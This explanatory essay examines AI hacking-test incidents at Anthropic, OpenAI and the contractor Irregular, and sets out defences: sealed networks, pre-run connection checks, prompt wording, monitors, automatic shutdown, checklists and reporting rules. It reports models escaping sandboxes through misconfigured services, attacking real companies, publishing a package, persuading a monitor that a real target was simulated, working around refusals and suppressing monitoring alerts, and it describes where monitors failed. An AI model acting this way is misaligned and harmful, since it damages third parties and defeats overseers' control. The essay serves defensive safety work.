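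If everything else had stayed the same but the model had stopped whenever it couldn't establish that a target was real or permitted, nobody would have been hurt. But no laboratory has shown that it has such a model. Sonnet 5, the best performer in Anthropic's imitation, still did something severely harmful in 12% of runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one severely harmful run in ten would be about 72%. The true rate is probably lower, but a contractor running thousands of simulations would need it to be far lower.

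The broken quit command was also a cause of the January incident, though neither side of the argument emphasises it. A working quit command would probably have prevented the harm, even though the connection was open, the prompt was wrong and nobody was watching.

So several changes would each have prevented at least some of the harm. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie described this situation in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), using a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit burned the house down only because there was flammable material nearby and no sprinkler, and a quite different set of conditions could also have started a fire. Investigators can truthfully say both that the short circuit was the cause and that a sprinkler would have saved the house.

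People still tend to name one cause. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that we usually pick a deliberate act or something abnormal as the cause and treat everything else as background. Someone who thinks it normal for a model in a hacking test to attack whatever it can reach will therefore blame the misconfigured connection, while someone who expects people to make occasional configuration mistakes will blame the model for exploiting this one.

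### What the label decides

The label matters because it determines who has to change something. If the problem is called "misconfiguration", it is Irregular's to fix, and Irregular corrected its setting within a day of learning about it. If it is called "misalignment", it is up to Anthropic, which made the model and needs months to train a better one. If the cause was deadlines and unclear orders, both companies have to change how they do business with each other, and the clients may have to wait longer for their results.

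"Human error" fairly describes why the connection was open, but it is too narrow an explanation of the harm. It can encourage a company to retrain an engineer without changing the deadline, the broken quit command or the model. Isolation should still come first, because it is quick to apply and works whether a model is careful or reckless. The model's own conduct matters most in tests and products that need a live connection and so cannot be isolated.

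Treating the incidents as purely operational would also have left Anthropic with a mistaken view of its model. Its checks before release had not revealed how far Mythos 5 would go, and the company learned this only because somebody had left a network open. Closing the connection and looking no further would have made its tests safer without correcting that view. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise, on a simulated internet, to the tests it runs before each release.

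## Which technical checks catch a mistake before it does harm?

After the Claude incidents, Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Testers can add checks at every stage from set-up to shutdown, and each catches some human errors and misses others. It also matters what happens when somebody forgets a check. Equipment fails safe if a breakdown leaves it in a safe state, as when a lift's brakes clamp shut in a power cut. Similarly, a check on an AI test fails safe if forgetting it delays or stops the test.

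### Sealing the network

An engineer setting up a hacking test usually begins with the firewall. Under default deny, the firewall blocks every connection that nobody has explicitly allowed, so forgetting to allow a necessary connection is a safe mistake that only breaks the test. Default deny doesn't protect against a connection that someone allowed because they wrongly thought the test needed it, or allowed for one job and never removed. And if new environments start open and an engineer must remember to apply default deny, forgetting leaves them open.

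A second control outside the sandbox can catch a mistake in the first. OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network isolation around its high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, the group of machines that run the sandboxes. In the July attack, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's direct connection even after the agent had taken full control of the virtual machine around its container, which is some evidence that an outer control helps.

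But a second layer doesn't help if both layers trust the same service, such as the package server the agent got out through. OpenAI has therefore barred high-risk work from indirect as well as direct internet access. On July 19, agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure created new public entry points to it, so the company is also adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary.

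A second firewall might not have helped at Irregular either, if the same person had configured both from the same mistaken order.

A missing outer layer is hard to notice because the inner one keeps blocking traffic. Engineers can test the outer layer by opening the inner one on a machine with no model running and seeing whether anything gets through. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses. It argues that one inspection is not enough, because several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can create a gap. But in August it described much of this testing as unfinished, so it had made more progress on the two layers than on checking that they worked. The escape through a misconfigured DNS resolver happened 25 days after that report.

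### Trying to connect before the run

The most direct check is to try to reach the internet from inside the environment. A small program tries to contact outside addresses, and the run goes ahead only if every attempt fails. This exposes an open connection whether the cause was a wrong menu choice, a rule that nobody restored or a misunderstanding between two companies.

The program can find only the routes it tries, so it should cover the container, every target machine, and supporting services such as the package server and the DNS resolver. It also can't detect a connection that opens after it finishes, so testers need to repeat it during long runs.

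A failed attempt to reach the internet can also be misleading. If the script contains a mistyped address, or the outside site is down, every attempt will fail and the environment will look sealed. The CDC's staff made a similar error when they took 24 hours without growth as proof that their anthrax was dead. Testers can guard against this by running the same script on a machine they know is online, where every attempt should succeed.

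If a person has to start this check by hand, it does not fail safe, because a run without the check looks like any other. The remedy is for the software that launches each run to block it unless there is a recent pass, so that forgetting the check only delays the run.

Anthropic also asks outside testers to run a tougher trial. The model under test first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The trial requires close human supervision and no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox around the first. It can reveal faults that nobody thought to write a scripted check for. A failure to escape is weaker evidence than an escape, because the real test may involve thousands of runs, and the model may try something new in one of them. Anthropic therefore recommends a long trial before the evaluation begins.

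The simple connection program should run before anyone tells a capable model to escape, because the model could escape if somebody has left the network open. Three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave a similar warning in their October 2026 advice on AI testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they recommend using AI systems to attack the controls only where this could not harm critical systems.

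### Making sure the task can be solved

Anthropic also requires testers to confirm that each challenge can be solved in principle, because agents often look for another way when the target is offline or the task is impossible. This check catches mistakes by the exercise's builders, such as a missing file or a practice machine left switched off. The easiest method is to replay a known solution and see whether it retrieves the hidden text. A task's author can write a solution even if no model has found one, so the check doesn't make the test easier. For each of OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks, a replay would have shown whether the task was hard or broken.

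At least two of the four Claude incidents might have passed this check at the start. The research model's target worked for 24 hours and then shut down, and the January model broke its own target during the run. Testers therefore have to compare the target's time limit with the run's, keep checking that the target responds, and end the run if it stops responding.

A task that is solvable but too hard for the model leaves it in much the same position. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work, the more likely the model was to probe its sandbox. A shorter limit would reduce that risk but would also make the test a poorer measure of the most a model can do.

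Confirming that a task works removes one reason for a model to look for a way out, but it doesn't close any connections. If somebody forgets this check, a broken task will still start, so here too the launching software has to block any task that hasn't passed.

### Orders and claims in the prompt

Anthropic now wants every prompt to name the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It wants the boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access").

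The claim that a model is offline describes a network that the person writing the prompt may be unable to see. If the claim is true, it adds little because the firewall already blocks the connection. A false claim doesn't prohibit the model from using the connection, and it gives the model a reason to treat a real website as simulated. Anthropic thinks its own prompts may have had this effect.

An instruction remains correct whether the network connection is open or closed, so the person who writes it can be wrong about the network without misleading the model. A monitor can also compare the model's actions with the instruction.

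The replays with Opus 4.7 showed that instructions change what models do. OpenAI saw a larger effect in preliminary experiments with ExploitGym. When it used the instructions and software from its coding product, its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the level under its usual, more general test prompts. Because OpenAI changed both at once, the effect of the instructions alone is unknown.

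Clear wording in a prompt therefore protects against its author's false belief about the network, but it can't guarantee that the model will obey. The software that launches a test can reject a prompt that states no scope, but it can't easily tell whether a stated scope is correct.

### A sample pre-run procedure

The following example is for a hacking test that should be offline. It combines Anthropic's requirements with a few additions.

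1. Build fresh machines from the reviewed template. Allow one outside connection, to the service that runs the model, and keep the credentials for that service outside the environment.
2. Run the connection program in the container, on every target machine and through every supporting service. Every attempt must fail.
3. Run the same program on a machine that is known to be online. Every attempt must succeed.
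4. Replay the known solution from start to finish. Confirm that the targets will stay on for longer than the run can last.
5. Look up every invented company name and web address to see whether a real one matches or nearly matches.
6. Read the prompt. Remove any claim about the network, and state the limits as instructions.
7. Use the model's quit command and confirm that the run ends.
8. Trigger the monitor with a harmless forbidden action. Confirm that it stops the run and alerts the person on call.
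9. Save the results with the settings. Start the run only if every step has passed, and repeat step 2 at regular intervals until the run ends.

The credentials in step 1 matter because an agent that obtained them might be able to start more, unmonitored copies of the model. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies single out unmonitored use of a model as a channel that needs particular attention.

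Step 2 would probably have exposed the open connection in three of the four Claude incidents. It would have caught the Mythos 5 case only if the program had also run on whatever system the stolen credentials gave the model access to.

Software would have to do most of these steps, because a person who spent one minute on each of 1,000 runs would need almost 17 hours, roughly a quarter to a third of Irregular's usual turnaround. Steps 5 and 6 need human judgement, but only once per exercise, as long as a program repeats the name search before later runs to catch newly registered domains.

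### Watching the run

Once a run has started, a monitor has to catch whatever the earlier checks missed. Anthropic requires testers to continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor can follow fixed rules or be another AI model, but it must be given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

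In an offline test, a fixed rule can end the run at the first contact with an outside address. In the Mythos 5 case, such a rule would have ended the run more than 1,300 actions before the model published its package.

Judging the model's conduct is harder, because an attack on a permitted target resembles an attack on a real company. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a monitor that caught every incident but wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of harmless runs would raise at least 100 false alarms for every real incident.

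Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. The monitors included the cyber safeguards on its released models and auto mode, a feature of its programming tool Claude Code that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic also tested an offline monitor, which checks transcripts after the event.

| Share of the model's steps that each monitor flagged | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
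|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards, judging actions only | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | about 1% | about 50% | incident flagged, share not published |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | about 50% | not published | not published |

The offline monitor had accepted Mythos 5's claim of a simulation, but it flagged about half of the model's actions when Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning would not always help, however. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it had caused. A laboratory could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and stop if either raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

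A monitor that flags only a small share of actions could still prevent harm if it ended the run at the first flag. Auto mode refuses a single action and lets the model carry on, so blocking 7% of the research model's actions might not have prevented the harm. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around auto mode's refusals, whereas Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. But ending runs at the first flag would make many hacking tests impossible. Anthropic leaves both auto mode and the cyber safeguards out of such tests because they flag too much.

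The most important monitor for future tests is the new one Anthropic built for its own sandboxes. It checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and blocks an action before it takes effect. Anthropic reports that the monitor catches the behaviour in these incidents "reliably", but has given no detection rate.

OpenAI says that monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It also tested a review system from its coding product, in which a second model examines risky actions. OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

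All of these are the companies' own retrospective tests. Neither company has published how often its new monitors stop a harmless hacking run, so it is unclear whether staff could leave them switched on. A better test would have outsiders stage misbehaviour that the monitors' designers had never seen. The US agencies recommend a similar test, in which both people and AI systems try to defeat the monitors.

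A monitor can catch an open connection that everyone overlooked, but it can't correct an error in the scope that people give it. If the scope wrongly lists a real company's address, the monitor won't flag an attack on that company. Forgetting to switch the monitor on is also dangerous, because the lack of alerts looks the same as when nothing is wrong. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months without anyone noticing. To fail safe, a run must stop whenever the monitor stops reporting. The US agencies ask for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering.

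Another suggested check is a canary, a decoy such as a file or account that nobody has a proper reason to touch. Any use of one shows that an agent has gone outside its bounds, so nobody has to interpret what it was trying to do.

### Ending the run

An alert prevents harm only if something stops the model in time. Anthropic's new monitor ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI relies more on its staff. Its system is meant to notify teams within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

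Under those limits, up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. Opus 4.7 probably needed about half that time to start downloading a real company's data after finding its site. Participants in a NIST workshop similarly warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

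Automatic termination protects against a responder who hesitates, sleeps through an alert or wrongly decides that a test can continue. It works only if the monitor detects the problem, and it can't undo harm that has already spread. For example, ending Mythos 5's run would not have removed its package from PyPI.

A test run fails safe if it needs regular permission to continue, much as a train stops when the driver releases the pedal. A monitor would renew that permission every few minutes, and the run would end if the monitor crashed or lost its connection. But a minor network fault could then destroy a day's work, which may tempt engineers to lengthen the interval or turn the feature off.

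After the run, testers should save the logs, revoke the credentials and destroy the machines, in that order. The US agencies recommend single-use machines where possible and want operators to preserve whatever an investigation needs. At OpenAI on July 19, agents in a separate run used material that earlier agents had left on the package server to regain administrator access to it. Fresh containers would not have prevented this, because the runs shared that server.

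A saved record can also help years later. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that testers should record the configuration of every evaluation. If a tester later finds a fault, it can tell each client which runs were affected. Anthropic had to infer which runs were affected from transcripts, and its first search missed some. But a record of only the intended settings would have wrongly listed Irregular's tests as offline, so the record also has to include the results of the connection attempts.

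### What the independent guidance adds

On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents. The document calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order on official vocabulary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

They agree with Anthropic's requirements on the main points, including a strict list of permitted network addresses and testing of the controls. They also assume that people will make mistakes. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". One of the document's example incidents is an agent exploiting a weakness that somebody introduced by mistake.

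The agencies' advice is more useful than Anthropic's rules for restarting after an incident, but less useful to an engineer preparing a single test. The agencies advise operators to confirm that the monitors, logging, list of permitted addresses and shutdown mechanism all work before agents resume. The Vanguard USA's summary of the federal practices doesn't mention a solvability check or the wording of prompts.

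In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices list four places to monitor (the model, the testing software, the host machine and the network) but leave out accounts and credentials. His company has a commercial interest in security products, but OpenAI's experience supports his objection, since its July 19 alert came from unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server.

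Guidance from the contractors who run these tests would be valuable, because they see problems at several laboratories. In August, Irregular promised a white paper on secure testing, including standards for internet access, but gave no publication date, according to The Record. The company appears not to have published it by late November 2026. Woodward, the computer scientist who criticised Irregular's account, also complained that its promised improvements had no deadlines, named owners or criteria that an outsider could check.

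Anthropic's requirements have a similar gap, because its August post did not explain how it would confirm that a tester carries out the checks. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the requirements, and has since resumed outside hacking tests. To confirm that testers comply, it could start by asking for the saved results of the connection attempts before each run.

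## Which working practices keep people from cutting corners?

Technical checks protect a test only while people keep running them and act on the results. Hospitals and airlines have tried many ways of getting staff to do this, and researchers have measured how well some of them work. AI laboratories have to rely on evidence from these fields. In medicine, several practices worked well in early trials but had much less effect when managers introduced them widely.

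### Checklists

In 2007 and 2008, Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a 19-item surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff paused at three points in each operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the incision site. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009) reports that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

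The Canadian province of Ontario then had nearly all its hospitals adopt checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the change. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both changes. Ontario's patients were already doing well, which left less room for improvement. But many surgeons suspected that staff were filling in the form without doing the checks.

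A children's hospital in Texas recorded its pre-incision checklist as complete in all 142 operations that Shauna Levy and colleagues studied. Observers in the room found that no team had carried out every item, and that teams completed an average of four out of 13. Checklists can still work when staff use them properly. In a Norwegian trial that randomised the order in which surgical departments started using one, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

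In an AI test, the checklist item that engineers are most likely to start ticking without checking is the one confirming that the network is sealed, because a tick takes a second and skipping the check is nearly always harmless. A laboratory can make this less likely by asking for the saved output of the connection attempts instead of a tick. It can also remove items that software already enforces, so that people give their attention to the few that need judgement. Completion records won't show whether these changes have worked, so someone has to watch an engineer set up a test now and then, as Levy's observers did.

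### A second person

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a dangerous drug before a patient receives it. Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2020) and found too little evidence that this prevents errors. They rated only three studies as good. One linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Across all the studies, that rate ranged from 52% to 97%.

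Few of the studies recorded whether the second check was independent. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues later watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses. Only about 1% of the compulsory double checks were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse had told the second what to expect, and these checks made no clear difference to the number of errors. The research is therefore a poor guide to what an independent check could achieve, though it gives a good idea of what busy colleagues do when a rule requires one.

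Checkers also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A careful reviewer who has approved 300 sealed environments in a row faces the same difficulty if open connections are rare.

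Airports deal with this by adding fake images of weapons to luggage scans. A laboratory could deliberately leave a harmless connection open before some reviews, with no model running, and tell the reviewer afterwards. The second reviewer should also start without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

### Who may stop a test

Giving everyone the right to stop work is easy, and many industrial firms have done it, but workers still have to recognize when a problem is serious enough to use it. The workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig already had this right in April 2010. When a test of the well showed abnormal pressure, the crew accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that night, killing 11 people.

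Two small experiments on nurses suggest that people are more willing to refuse an unsafe order when they know the drug involved and can consult colleagues. In 1966, Charles Hofling's team had a stranger telephone nurses, claim to be a doctor and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew and let them consult colleagues, only two of 18 complied. These results suggest that an on-call engineer facing an odd alert alone at night should have someone to phone who knows how models behave.

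OpenAI has gone further and now expects paged teams to pause a test unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have required a pause on June 27, because the responders had confirmed that their alarm was real.

The rule has gaps. Only the most severe alerts page people around the clock, so a severe alert graded too low could wait until morning. Alerts may also fail to arrive. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

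The rule will most likely weaken through exceptions. A team that is 14 hours into a 15-hour run will ask for another 30 minutes, and if nothing goes wrong, the next team will ask too. OpenAI could slow this by recording who granted each extension and why, and by having someone with no stake in the runs check the total every month for a steady rise, which would show that extensions were becoming routine.

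OpenAI also plans to settle its decision rights, meaning who has the final say on particular steps in an incident. Its August plan listed pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, notifying the people affected and approving a restart. Restart approval matters because the restart on July 7 was as consequential as the failure to stop on June 27. The plan did not assign these decisions to particular posts. Until a company assigns them, an engineer who wants to stop a run on a Sunday has to work out whose permission to ask.

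### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a controller's clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots. The US aviation regulator responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA, which cannot punish anyone, runs it and removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

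NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected well over a million reports, which NASA uses to warn the aviation industry about particular hazards. It is hard to show how many accidents this has prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is.

People don't report problems they fail to recognise. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the cases in which care harmed Medicare patients. In about six in ten cases, staff had not thought the event was one they should report. The OpenAI team that saw agents online in late May might also have failed to recognise a problem. A laboratory could give staff a short list of events to report no matter what they think caused them, starting with any outside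 connection from a sealed test.

In a blameless review after an incident, investigators agree not to punish honest mistakes so that people will explain what they did. Amy Edmondson, who studied hospital wards in the 1990s, found that better-led teams reported more errors, apparently because their members felt safer admitting them. A manager who treats a rising number of reports as bad performance will therefore get fewer reports and learn less. Staff also report less when they never hear what happened to their reports, which is one reason NASA publishes a monthly bulletin of lessons from the reports it receives.

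A confidential reporting channel depends on staff believing that they won't be punished for using it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that fear could stop people from reporting problems even if OpenAI's account is correct.

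Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code forbids AI developers to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a serious danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report. This protection does not cover a contractor's engineer who realises that the network has been open for days, because the engineer does not work for the developer.

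### Drills

Maternity wards provide some of the best evidence on emergency drills. In 2006, Tim Draycott and colleagues reported that the rate of babies born in poor condition at a Bristol hospital fell from about 87 to 45 per 10,000 after it trained all its maternity staff together in simulated emergencies. But when researchers introduced the training across 12 Scottish maternity units in a randomised trial, they found no overall effect. As with surgical checklists, the hospital that developed the practice got more from it than those that received it later.

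Drills work well with checklists, because people under stress forget steps they know. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises in 2013. The teams missed 6% of the vital steps when they had a crisis checklist and 23% when they worked from memory.

A laboratory could replay the alert of June 27 to an on-call engineer without warning and time how long the engineer takes to stop the run. Drills would also test the equipment. OpenAI is developing tools to halt every test of a given type across the company, and staff should find out in a drill, rather than in a real incident, whether those tools miss any machines. Drills become less useful when everyone knows the date and the correct response. Organisers can slow this by changing the scenario and including false alarms, so that staff practise deciding whether to stop a run as well as stopping it.

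### One name for each setting

An experiment by Thomas Moriarty supports making one person responsible for each setting. On a New York beach in the 1970s, a researcher asked a stranger either to watch his belongings or for a light, then walked away. When an accomplice took the researcher's radio, 95% of those who had agreed to watch his belongings tried to stop the theft, compared with 20% of the others. The effect may be smaller in an AI laboratory, because remembering a firewall rule for a year is harder than guarding a radio for a few minutes.

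Making one person responsible would not quite have been enough at Irregular, because the contractor controlled the network and the client wrote the prompt. One person at the contractor should be responsible for the network setting, and one at the client should refuse to start the test until they have seen proof that the network is sealed.

Ownership stops working when the owner changes jobs or has so many settings that they own them in name only. Having exceptions expire unless their owner renews them addresses the first problem, because an exception will lapse after its owner leaves. One engineer renewing 200 exceptions in the same afternoon is a sign of the second.

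### Anthropic's freeze

The month-long freeze of training environments in April gave Anthropic's staff time for work people normally put off. Anthropic rebuilt its review process while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. Every repaired environment had to be recertified before entering another training run.

Ordinary review had missed problems in more than 10% of environments. That figure is weaker evidence of whether the freeze worked, because Anthropic has not published the share of faulty environments a few months later. The company acknowledges that some still get past its checks. Recertification slows decay because an environment loses its approval and must be approved again. It would work better if approval also expired on a fixed date, because an environment that nobody flags can otherwise stay certified indefinitely.

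Anthropic's product teams paused most new features while about 150 of their engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria make it harder for a manager to declare the job finished just because a launch is due. Anthropic has not published the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they were. The criteria also could not help with work that nobody had listed, such as outside contractors' tests.

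### Outsiders inside the laboratory

Staff may take more care if someone independent can see their work. Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish findings on incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

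Not all of Anthropic's evaluators are equally independent. One of them, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

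OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts these six, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

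Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Under one condition he quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused. In May and June, the most important evidence at OpenAI was what a few employees had seen and whom they had told, which would be hard to find without being able to read messages or talk freely to staff.

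These evaluators probably wouldn't catch a misconfigured test at a contractor. The assignments listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* cover how models behave, what happens inside them during training, and whether OpenAI's own tests and monitors would detect misconduct. None covers a contractor's network. METR has a wider role at Anthropic, but Anthropic can give it access only to Anthropic's own systems, and the connection was on Irregular's machines. METR could still ask for proof that each outside test was sealed, and report any case where there was none.

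Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the January incident while assembling transcripts for METR. Having to hand over records can therefore expose a company's mistakes even before an outsider reads them.

### What the law would reach

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. Section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code defines four kinds. Two involve death or bodily injury, and a third involves harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Claude incidents probably fit none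 of these, because nobody was hurt and the models used an open connection. The duty to report also applies to companies that train advanced models, not to contractors that only test them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The deadline would speed up a notice like OpenAI's about the Medicare portal only if the event met the law's definition of an incident.

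The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is broader in one respect, because its definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) includes serious harm to property. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents without undue delay. Deleting a company's records might qualify if the loss were large enough. But Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers could disagree about whether that exemption covers a test that everyone believed was sealed while the AI system was in fact attacking a real company. The EU's code of practice for these providers is clearer. Signatories commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

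Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires an outside auditor to inspect test environments. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The September White House accord commits the companies that signed it to use external auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary.

After Anthropic disclosed that its AI model had sent police a false tip, the US administration told AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* describes this as both a call and an obligation, so it is unclear whether companies are legally required to comply.

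A lawsuit may reach further than any of these rules. On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its testing, and that this failure was a public nuisance and violated the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations. The argument doesn't seem to depend on who owns the machines, so if it succeeds, a developer could be liable for a test it sent to a contractor.

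A contract can impose duties on the contractor directly. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their contracts with evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that start in the vendor's environment and reach theirs. It also warns that logs are of little use if no one queries them. A laboratory could require its contractor to name the owner of each network setting, hand over the connection results before a run, and report any open connection within a day, even if it did no harm. The businesses that Claude broke into had no contract with anyone involved, so they would still depend on the laboratory to enforce these terms.

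### Does procedure cost more than it saves?

People get around procedures that slow them down. Ross Koppel and colleagues studied hospitals where nurses had to scan a patient's wristband and the drug before giving it. Their paper, *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), describes 15 kinds of workaround, such as keeping spare copies of patients' barcodes on a cart. Nurses overrode the system's warnings for about one in ten of the drugs they recorded. Many had a reason, such as a dead battery or a barcode that would not scan. An engineer who has to wait two hours for permission to install a package has a similar incentive to open the firewall.

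Delay can also reduce safety in a laboratory. If the release date is fixed, a week spent on paperwork leaves less time to find out what the model can do. This is a strong objection to slow procedures, but it assumes that the release date can't be moved. The executives who told worried employees at OpenAI that tests had to move as quickly as possible could have chosen a different schedule.

The usual argument for checks is that an incident takes more time than the checks would have. After July, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some of those environments were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. These stoppages are good evidence that incidents cause long delays, but not all of that time was lost, because staff used it for repairs the company needed anyway.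 Precautions can cause delays too, as Anthropic's April freeze did when it stopped changes for about a month.

No laboratory has published how many hours it spends on checks or loses to pauses, but a rough calculation can show when checks are worth the delay. Suppose checks delay testing by one week a year and an incident stops it for four weeks. Judged by time alone, the checks are worthwhile only if they lower the yearly chance of an incident by at least 25 percentage points. If software does most of the checking and the delay falls to one day, a reduction of about four points is enough. Both thresholds would be lower if the laboratory also counted the losses of the companies its models broke into.
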